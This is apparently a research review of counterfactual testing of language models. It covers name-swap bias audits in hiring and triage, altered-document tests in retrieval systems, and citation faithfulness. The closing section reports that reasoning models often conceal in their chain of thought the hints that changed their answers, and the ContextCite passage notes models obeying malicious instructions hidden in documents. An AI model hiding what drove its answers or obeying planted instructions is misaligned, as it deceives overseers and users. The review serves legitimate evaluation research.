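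Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias first reversed the preferences that models had learned from their training data and later moved the models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but their panel contains only one model from 2023, and they did not test the effect of training. Release date also doesn't explain all the variation, since two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.0 and 0.2 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues also switched off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning, which an employer might leave on.

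### Emergency triage

Young and Matthews based *EQUITRIAGE* on records from an emergency department in Boston. A model read a patient's age, gender, symptoms, vital signs and medications, along with an invented first name, and rated the case from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). For 9,346 patients, they created a second version of the record, switching the gender and replacing the first name with one typical of the new gender and the same race.

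As described earlier, the swap changed many ratings in all five models. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in ten. In Gemini-3-Flash, the bias against women increased with the patient's age. Slightly more changes went against men among patients under 45, but among those 65 and over, changes against women were twice as common as changes against men. In human care, by contrast, the gap in deaths from heart attacks is widest for younger women, so an audit that looked only for known human biases could have missed Gemini's bias against older women.

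Young and Matthews also tested whether removing the name, age and gender would make the ratings fairer. Removing these details should make the two versions of a patient identical, so any difference between their ratings must be sampling noise. The ratings still differed in 0.5% of pairs for Gemini, 11.9% for DeepSeek and 63.5% for Nemotron-3-Super. Young and Matthews treat the high figures as a failure of the remedy rather than as noise. But noise at these rates could also account for nearly all of DeepSeek's original flip rate of 12.0% and all of Nemotron's 43.8%. Young and Matthews cannot rule this out because they measured a noise floor only for Gemini. However, a model may be less consistent when it has less information, so the original ratings may have been less noisy.

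Noise is still a poor explanation for DeepSeek's 2.15-to-1 imbalance against women, because the changes split evenly once the patient's identity was gone.

The researchers then separated the effect of the name from that of the stated gender. When they changed only the gender and pronouns, 11.0% of DeepSeek's ratings changed, and the woman got the worse rating 1.57 times as often as the man. When they replaced the name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, 9.9% changed, with no clear direction. The stated gender therefore has its own effect, and a matching name seems to strengthen it.

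The results for Gemini are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender altered 19.2% of ratings, evenly split between men and women, and changing only the name altered 18.5%. Changing both altered just 11.7%, but the woman fared worse 1.34 times as often as the man. Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini's bias comes from the combination of name and gender. However, they ran the separate swaps on a different server from the main experiment, and they seem to have compared the new ratings with original ones from the main run. If so, some of the changes may come from the difference between servers. Their noise floor of 0.4% does not include any such difference, because they measured it on a single server.

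The swap revealed a bias in DeepSeek that a common statistical check, which tests whether a given rating means the same for both groups, would have missed. At each level of urgency, the hospital had admitted nearly equal shares of women and men, differing by at most 1.3 percentage points. Neither test measures real triage, where a nurse can see how the patient looks, breathes and walks.

### Why audits disagree about who benefits

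The choice of output is one reason. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them old, estimate a salary, recommend job titles and write a short assessment for each of 2,484 résumés. All five models estimated higher average salaries for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%, but their job recommendations leaned only slightly towards management roles for men, so an audit of job titles alone would have found much less difference in treatment.

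GPT-3.5 appears in three of the hiring audits, although the exact versions may differ, and it did not always favour the same group.

| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | What differed between versions | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5 | Name, pronouns and other signs of race or gender | Women; Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants |
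| Gao and colleagues | Accept or reject candidates for a phone interview | Name only | Men; white applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions of character | Men |

The audits in the table also swapped different things. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, the men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic". The researchers then gave both versions of 300 résumés identical descriptions. When told to act as an ordinary recruiter, three of four models still estimated a higher salary for the version with a man's name, title and pronouns. When told to act as a senior expert, only one of the four did. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

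Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that realistic hiring details can reveal differences that simple prompts do not. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, plain instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Gaebler and colleagues saw no such change when they moved the job in their prompts to another state, but those prompts already contained a full application and a job description.

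The wording of the instructions can also change the direction of a result, and the same instruction can affect models differently. In *EQUITRIAGE*, GPT-4.1 Nano showed no clear preference under the standard prompt, with 1.11 changes against women for each one against men. When Young and Matthews told it to ignore demographics, the ratio fell to 0.80, meaning more changes went against men. The same instruction reduced Gemini's bias against women from 1.34 to 1.10 and barely affected DeepSeek's.

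The format of the answer alone can create an apparent preference. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of 620 résumés and nine models, warns that fairness audits often fail to check for this. For example, a model may favour whichever candidate comes first, and an auditor who always puts the same group first would mistake this for bias towards that group.

Other audits measure how a model talks to people. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice, stating the user's age, gender and nationality instead of using a name. Neither model refused anyone, so counting refusals would have shown no difference between groups. But GPT-4 used more cautious words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men. The researchers collected only one answer for each combination of prompt and identity, so small effects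 are hard to separate from sampling noise.

The audits' results can therefore differ without any of them being wrong. Together they show that some models treat some groups differently in particular tasks, usually by a few percentage points or less. They do not support a general claim that language models favour white men, or that they favour women and minorities. Newer models do not reliably reproduce the preference for white-sounding names found among employers. In Gao and colleagues' audit, any clear racial preference in newer models was against white-sounding names.

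### An auditor with one task and one prompt

Suppose an auditor tests a model with a single template that asks it to accept or reject warehouse workers. The result applies directly to an employer's decisions if the employer uses exactly that template, with the same model and similar applications. If the auditor invented the template, a finding of no bias is weak evidence about the real system. Given Karvonen and Marks's result, a short, artificial prompt is particularly poor evidence of fairness.

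The auditor should therefore copy the real setting as closely as possible, including the job description, the documents, the answer format and whether the model reasons before answering. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the threshold for a pass. Another auditor can then repeat the test under the same conditions.

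Adding more candidates makes the estimate more precise for one template, but it can't show how the model would respond to another. Suppose the true gap varies between reasonable templates with variance τ². With k templates and n pairs of candidates in total, the variance of the estimated average gap is roughly

τ²/k + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance between pairs. If the gap typically varies by two percentage points from one template to another, a single template leaves an uncertainty of about two points even with a million candidates. Ten templates reduce it to about 0.6 points.

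A name-swap test with too few pairs can miss a real gap. If GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved as it did in Gao and colleagues' audit, a test with 100 pairs would produce about six disagreements, four favouring the white-sounding name and two favouring the Black-sounding one, which could not be distinguished from chance. An auditor would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

Opposite effects can also cancel out and leave an average near zero, as they did among the employers that favoured men and those that favoured women. The auditor can check for this by choosing a few subgroups in advance, such as different kinds of job, and correcting for the extra tests. The whole audit has to be repeated when the employer changes the model, because even models from the same company can differ. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white-sounding names, its GPT-4o mini favoured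 Black-sounding names and its GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference.

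## What else changes when a name is swapped?

An auditor who replaces "Emily" with "Lakisha" usually wants to know how a model treats white and Black applicants. But names also hint at a person's class, age, religion and family origins, and they differ in how often they appear in the training data and how many tokens they take up. A name swap can change several of these at once, and any of them could have changed the output.

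### What people read from a name

In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) used New York birth records to find names that match on race but not on class. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of boys with the name have Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. If one auditor compared "Jake" with "DaQuan" and another compared it with "Jabari", both would report the effect of a Black name, even though the two names differ in class.

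Gaddis then asked 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with various names. They identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were most typical of less educated mothers, but only 59.5% of the time when they were most typical of more educated mothers. They also recognised Black first names more often when the surname was typically Black, such as Washington (82.5%), than when it was typically white, such as Becker (66.5%).

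An auditor who picks higher-status Black names to remove the class signal will therefore also weaken the racial signal. Suppose employers call back applicants they believe to be Black ten percentage points less often than others. The measured gap would be about nine points for names that 92% of employers read as Black and six points for names that 60% read as Black, even though the employers are equally prejudiced in both tests.

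Changing a name can change the social class it signals as well as the race, even when the person's qualifications are stated. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. Respondents guessed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names. In one survey, respondents were told each person's degree and still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with white names and the same degree. The gap was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities, but it remained.

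These surveys asked people to think about class, which a recruiter reading a CV may not do. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the employers in their experiment inferred class from names. Crabtree and colleagues still think that evidence of discrimination from name experiments most likely reflects both racial and class bias.

### Token counts and rare names

A model can also respond to features of a name that no employer would notice, such as how many tokens the name is split into. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examined 5,748 first names from US voter files using BERT, an early language model. White names and men's names were more likely than others to be a single token. White men's names are the most frequent in the training text, and frequent words tend to get their own token.

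To separate token count from race and gender, An and Rudinger chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of the three. They put each name into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and added wrong answers containing particular words. For each word, they measured how often the model chose the wrong answers containing it. When the person was called Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". Each name's profile consisted of hundreds of these rates.

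An and Rudinger then used a simple program to predict from these profiles which of two groups a name belonged to. If the model treated all names alike, the program would be right about half the time. It was right every time in separating single-token Black women's names from single-token white women's names, so token count could not explain the whole difference. But it could also separate names of the same race and gender by token count. The results were weaker for two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. An and Rudinger did not match the names on frequency, so some of the apparent effect of token count may be due to rarity.

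*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* looked for similar effects in document search using ColBERTv2, a model that scores how well a document matches a query. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", one professional profile scored 2.47 under the name Neha and 2.72 under the name Jasmine. The full experiment included 55,440 such comparisons, combining 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 profile templates.

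A smaller experiment compared name swaps with other edits:

| Edit | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| One first name for another | 11.4% |
| An invented word, such as "Zephyrox", for "Emily" | 13.7% |
| One institution for another | 4.7% |
| One adjective for another | 3.4% |
| One number word for another | 1.5% |

Swapping names changed the scores much more than most edits did, but so did replacing a name with an invented word that has no racial association. This doesn't rule out racial bias, because the invented word also removes a recognisable name. The experiment used only five swaps of each kind, so the order of the top two rows is uncertain.

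Race and gender accounted for some of the differences between names. The study measured how much each name affected the part of the score that comes from grammatical words in the query, such as "who" and "is". The eight combinations of race and gender explained 35% of the variation in these effects, compared with about 12% when the labels were shuffled. Adjusting for token count reduced the 35% only to 33%. But for predicting the effect of a held-out name, short sequences of letters worked about as well as race and gender together. Spelling and social associations overlap too much for this result to separate them.

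### A class signal that does not reach the decision

A model can associate a name with high status without that association affecting its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with Santiago's elite. Eight models were tested on ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, because elite surnames are often unusual and a model might respond only to their rarity.

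Abdullah X first asked the models to divide 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as universities of higher or lower prestige. All eight models gave more points for high-status backgrounds to elite surnames than to rare ones. The difference between elite and common surnames ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The models then scored candidates who were identical except for their surnames for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. For five of the eight models, including Gemini, the difference between elite and common surnames was equivalent to zero within a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were less certain but showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions (r = 0.20, p = 0.63), although eight models are too few to measure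 that relationship well.

One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, responded to names but not to their status. It scored candidates lower when a surname was visible, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. A researcher comparing named candidates with anonymous ones could easily have mistaken this for a bias against one group.

So showing that a name suggests class is not enough to explain a gap in decisions. The auditor also has to vary class and see whether the decisions change. But the Chilean result may not carry over to vaguer tasks, because each profile contained evidence on four relevant criteria. A model with less evidence might rely more on the surname.

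### Stating the group directly

An auditor can avoid the ambiguity of names by stating the group in the text, but this also changes more than one thing at once. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial terms into template sentences. For example, a dictionary-style definition of a cartoonist became a definition of a "White cartoonist" or an "Asian cartoonist". They trained ten models to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. On one set of templates, most of the models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than they did on average across groups. The same pattern often appeared when they prompted models without this training.

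Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that the cause is markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default, and they doubt that the models are biased against white people. American writers often state a person's race only when the person isn't white. A phrase such as "White cartoonist" is therefore unusual, and the template resembles the training text more closely for some groups than for others. They also found similar irregularities for default groups in gender and sexuality, which supports this explanation. They have not tested it directly, because that would probably require training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race consistently.

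### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Finding a name or phrase that changes only race is difficult in practice, and some scholars argue that it is impossible even in principle.

The idea they reject is common in law and statistics. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, took a test for employment discrimination from a US court case. According to Phenomenal World (2019), the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

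Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, developed a related definition for machine learning. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible outcome y,

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is a protected attribute such as race, a is the person's actual race, and a′ is another race. X is the rest of the model's input, and U stands for unobserved background factors. The left side is the distribution of predictions for the person as they are, and the right side is what that distribution would be if their race had been different. To calculate the right side, a researcher estimates U from what is known about the person, changes A to a′, and recalculates everything that depends on A, including parts of X.

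This last step distinguishes the definition from a name swap, which leaves the rest of the CV unchanged. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simplified version, let U be aggressiveness, let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and let the preference for red be X = U + A.

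An insurer that sets prices by X alone would pass a substitution test, because changing the race in the customer's file would not change the price. But its pricing isn't counterfactually fair, because the same driver would have a higher X as a member of the group and would pay more. A second insurer that sets prices by X − A, which equals U, would fail the test, because changing only the race in the file would change the price. Its pricing is still counterfactually fair, because X and A would have risen together if the driver had been a member of the group, leaving the price the same.

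Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model that separates race from its effects. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that this separation is a mistake. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experimenters can change the signs of race, as Murphy does in the comedy sketch the title refers to, where he wears white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. But if race is a social category, created by practices such as slavery and segregation, those signs affect how people interpret everything else about a person. A year without work may look like a sabbatical under one name and unemployment under another. Two CVs with the same words would then not describe equivalent applicants who differ only in race. Treating race as a separate variable reduces it to skin colour or a name, and leaves out the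 social meaning that makes discrimination a distinct wrong.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to causal models. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women had applied more often to the most competitive ones. A causal model shows sex influencing both the choice of department and the admission decision, and holds the department fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex. This assumes modularity, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay the same.

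Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the link between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society, and they compare it to the place of Mass in Catholicism. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, then in a modular model Catholicism would otherwise be unchanged, even though Mass is part of what defines the religion. They grant that one Catholic can stop going to Mass, just as an experimenter can edit one CV. But they argue that this doesn't separate the effect of being Catholic from the effect of Mass, because Mass is still a Catholic practice.

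If the class signal in a name is part of how racial discrimination works, matching Black and white names on class may remove part of the discrimination the auditor wants to measure. Crabtree and colleagues leave open whether to see the signal that way or as a flaw in the experiment, and say that researchers may take either view.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two earlier proposals for getting around the problem. Greiner and Rubin (2011) study the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change. Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a "bundle of sticks", or a cluster of components, and study the effects of changing individual ones. On this view, a researcher doesn't need to switch a person's whole race, and can instead change a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood, describe exactly what changed, and measure the result. This approach suits language models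 well because an auditor can change one part of a prompt and leave every other word the same.

The two sides can agree that an output depends on a name, but they disagree about what that dependence implies about race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) warn that researchers often equate the effect of perceived race with racial discrimination in the legal sense, so these studies could establish or discredit claims in court. Sen and Wasow's approach gives auditors a precise question to test, but it doesn't determine which components belong to race or guarantee that the components' effects can be added together.

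### A design that varies the parts

Suppose an auditor wants to test a model that selects applicants for interview. The auditor chooses 40 names, ten in each of four groups: Black and white names typical of more educated and less educated families. A survey confirms that people read the names as intended. The auditor then puts every name on the same large set of CVs and gets these invented results:

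| Share of applicants selected | Higher-status names | Lower-status names |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 50% | 46% |
| Black names | 47% | 40% |

An auditor who had compared only a higher-status white name with a lower-status Black name would have found a gap of ten points and might have attributed it all to race. The full design shows a racial gap at both levels of status, so class alone cannot explain the result. But there is no single correct way to divide the ten points, because the split depends on which attribute is changed first. Changing race first attributes three points to race and seven to class, while changing class first attributes six to race and four to class. The design answers the objection that the names differed in class, but it does not answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because it can't show whether the class effect should count as racial discrimination.

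Using several names per group reduces the influence of any one name's peculiarities, such as a famous namesake. If selection rates for names within a group have a standard deviation of three points, a gap measured with one name per group would have a standard error of 4.2 points, however many CVs the auditor used. With ten names per group, the racial gap averaged over both levels of status is 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.95. The difference between the six-point and three-point gaps is much less certain, with a standard error of 1.9, and the auditor would need about 30 names per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. More names will not help if all the names in a group share some other feature, such as a religious association.

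The auditor should also swap names within each group, as Young and Matthews did when they replaced Keisha with Aaliyah. If these swaps change 9% of decisions and swaps between races change 10%, most of the changes come from using a different name, regardless of the race it suggests. This is a closer control than a paraphrase baseline because it edits the same word in the same place. However, it cannot rule out the effect of a feature other than race that all the names in a group share.

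Matching the groups on token count and frequency addresses the problem An and Rudinger identified. The auditor must count tokens separately for each model, since "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2. Frequency is harder to match because developers rarely publish their training data, so the auditor has to use birth records or public collections of web text instead. Matching leaves differences in spelling, age and religion, and it may exclude the most typical names. An and Rudinger point out that a disparity caused by tokens would still be unfair to the people with those names. An auditor who wants to measure the harm to real applicants should therefore test typical, unmatched names as well.

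Finally, the auditor can keep one name and state the applicant's race elsewhere in the CV. This removes both the risk that the model misses the racial signal and the differences in spelling and token count between names. To check for markedness, the auditor should include a third version that doesn't mention race, as Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest. They caution that this version is an imperfect stand-in for white applicants, because text that leaves race out describes people of many races. The explicit statement may still carry associations with class, but if it produces a gap in the same direction as the names do, the gap is unlikely to come from a quirk of the names.

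## Does an answer depend on the document the model was given?

Many chatbots search the web or a company's files before they answer, and add the documents they find to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. When the answer agrees with a document, the model may have used the document or learned the same fact in training. To find out which, a tester can replace the fact in the document with a plausible but false claim and ask the question again.

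### An altered date, step by step

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes the procedure. The tester picks a value, such as a date or a name, that appears both in the model's answer and in the supplied passages. They replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, so that the model can't read the original value from a missed copy. Then they run the question again. If the new answer contains the false value, the model used the passages. If it still contains the original value, the tester concludes that the model relied on its training. The tester discards answers that contain both values or neither as undetermined.

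Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tried several false values for each fact. One of their questions asks when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the House Administration Committee in the US Congress. The correct year, 1976, is in the document. They changed it and recorded the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Year in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 1975 |
| 1976 (unaltered) | 1976 |
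| 1965 | 1965 |
| 1987 | 1977 |
| 1899 | 1975 |
| 2053 | 1975 |

With 1965 in the document, the answer clearly came from the document. With 1899 or 2053, GPT-4o gave the same answer as with no document. A tester would conclude that the model relies on the document after trying only 1965, but might conclude that it ignores the document after trying only 1899. Yet the unaltered document seems to have corrected the answer from 1975 to 1976, although a one-year difference could also be sampling noise.

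The test took this form in 2021, when language models were much smaller. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote software that finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and swaps that answer for another throughout the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and summarised the results as a ratio:

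memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100 and the substitute 50 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. The ratio excludes the other 30 answers, which match neither.

Longpre and colleagues trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer questions. One version, trained on questions about news articles, still gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. On questions like those in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data reduced the ratio on one set of questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

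### What newer models do

Newer models usually follow the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five of them 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt contained one confident false sentence, for example naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often the models adopted the false fact:

| Model | False sentence, then the question | The same, after the model had given its own answer | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
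|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The high rates can't be explained by the models not knowing many of the true answers. Without any help, GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right and Claude 52%. In another version of the test, the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence. The model adopted the false fact 98% of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong.

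The second column of figures is harder to interpret. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model having committed to an answer earlier in the conversation, but the prompt's warning that a "new source disagrees" may also have contributed. DeepSeek did not keep to its own answer in all of the remaining 47% of cases, since about a quarter of its answers matched neither source.

For the last column, Jeripity Venkata used 100 of the questions and told the models that the document might contain errors. Telling them to use only the document had the opposite effect, and all five adopted the false fact almost every time. As with name swaps, the result depends on how the tester instructs the model.

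### Plausibility, confidence and fame

Wu and colleagues measured how the size of an error in a document affects whether a model adopts it. Across 1,294 questions on six topics, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. The model adopted a false value less often the further that value was from the model's own answer.

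Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its answer when it had no document. Each ten-point rise in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic.

GPT-4o adopted the document's false value 61% of the time when its own answer was right, compared with 31% for the 2024 version of Claude Opus. These rates are well below the figure of about 98% for newer models, probably partly because Wu and colleagues included absurd values. In a separate run, adding four more documents to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's rate from 58% to 38%.

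A model is also less likely to change its answer about a famous subject than about an obscure one. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject appeared in a model's training data. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 95% of the most obscure third of subjects and 71% of the most famous third.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, reports that models follow an altered document more readily when it contradicts a fact that never changes than when it contradicts one that changes regularly, such as who is prime minister. One might expect the opposite. Jeripity Venkata found no relation between a model's resistance to altered documents and how often editors had revised the subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but nearly all of those questions concerned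 stable facts.

### Use of the document or resistance to error?

The test's main weakness is that an altered document can look wrong. A model that reads the document and rejects an absurd date gives the same answer as a model that never used the document. The test may then measure how well the model resists errors rather than how it uses ordinary, accurate documents.

Another of Wu and colleagues' examples shows how this can mislead. They asked who partnered Whitney Jones in the doubles at a 2007 tennis tournament. Without a document, GPT-4o answered "Tatiana Poutchek". With the true document, it correctly answered "Sandy Gumulya". They then changed the name in the document to "Sandy Bubbleyumya", and GPT-4o again answered "Sandy Gumulya". Under the rules in *Cited but Unused*, an answer that keeps the original value counts as coming from training. But GPT-4o had given a different name without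 a document, so it very probably worked out the right name from the altered document. Choosing a plausible false value makes this kind of mistake less likely.

Even a plausible substitute name may not fit the passage, because the other sentences still describe the original person or place. Jeripity Venkata suggests that models detect this mismatch, but did not test it directly. Longpre and colleagues checked their own passages by hand and judged the swapped answer grammatical in 84% of the altered passages, against 98% for the originals.

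An edit can also disturb a model without contradicting anything. Longpre and colleagues replaced some names with equivalents, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". At least 15% of the answers then matched neither name, although 40% of a sample of these were other versions of the right name. *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* (Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues, 2023) changed the names in questions and in the worked examples placed before them. This should have made no difference, but it changed the accuracy of an early model by between −2.7 and +8.0 percentage points, depending on the task and the name. Swapping in an equivalent name therefore works as a paraphrase baseline for altered documents.

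A tester can avoid using false facts by comparing the model's answers when it is given the true document with its answers when it is given none. GPT-4o answered 47% of Wu and colleagues' questions correctly without a document and 94% with the right one. For questions about recent news, whose answers it could not have learned in training, the figures were 9% and 97%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o uses accurate documents, but the comparison can't show whether a model used the document for questions it can already answer.

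### Removing text instead of replacing it

A document usually contains many sentences, and the tester may want to know which of them mattered. Deleting them one at a time requires a run for each. *ContextCite* gets by with fewer runs by deleting many sentences at once. The software keeps or drops each sentence at random, with equal probability, and computes how likely the model would be to produce its original response from what remains. After repeating this, typically 32 times, it fits a simple model to the results:

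log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original response, and d is the number of sentences. Each v is 1 if the software kept that sentence and 0 if it dropped it. The weight w is the sentence's score, and b is the log-odds of the response when every sentence is dropped.

Suppose that b is −3, the sentence about Marta Olsen's prize in her CV has a weight of 5, and all other weights are zero. With that sentence in the CV, the log-odds are 2, so the model mentions the prize with a probability of 88%. Without it, the log-odds are −3 and the probability is 5%.

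The fitting method, LASSO, sets small weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which also explains why 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The runs still take 32 times as much compute as the original response, and they require token probabilities. The method works well for finding text that has controlled a response. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document and the model followed them, the instructions got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

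Removal and replacement can give opposite results. If a model has already learned that the United States fought Germany in 1917, removing the passage leaves the answer unchanged, but replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" may well change it, because the passage could override what the model had learned. For the tennis question, removing the document changed the answer, but substituting the comical name did not. Removal shows whether the model would have given the same answer without the document, while replacement is the better test of whether an error in the document would reach the user.

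Deletion also has problems. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John, which creates a new false fact. Deletion can also miss an indirect effect. Suppose a document supplies a man's year of birth and the response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence of the response stays in place during the test, and the age follows from it, so the document gets little or no credit for the age. Removing one document may also change nothing because another contains the same fact, a problem covered in a later section.

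### Citations added after the answer

Some chatbots cite the documents they were given, and readers assume that a cited statement came from the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement. A model can instead answer from its training and then look for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation.

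Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. It first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added only that phrase to the end of another document, and ran the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model was merely matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

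Wallat and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, because the figure comes from doctored documents, not ordinary citations. The document that the model had originally cited was also still in the prompt, so the model could have taken the answer from there and added a second, careless citation. The experiment shows that a citation can depend on matching words, but not that the answer came from training. Altering the fact in the cited passage is a more direct test. If the model still gives the original answer with the same citation, the citation is probably unfaithful, provided that the false fact was believable.

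### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text listed everything that influenced the answer, a substitution test would often be unnecessary. To check whether it does, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they look for any mention of the hint in its reasoning.

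Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Five kinds of hint were written text, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. These changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

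The reasoning acknowledged some types of hint far more often than others. The rate was 35.5% for hints that presented the answer as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the program judging the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge matters, because a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7% on the same 10,276 cases.

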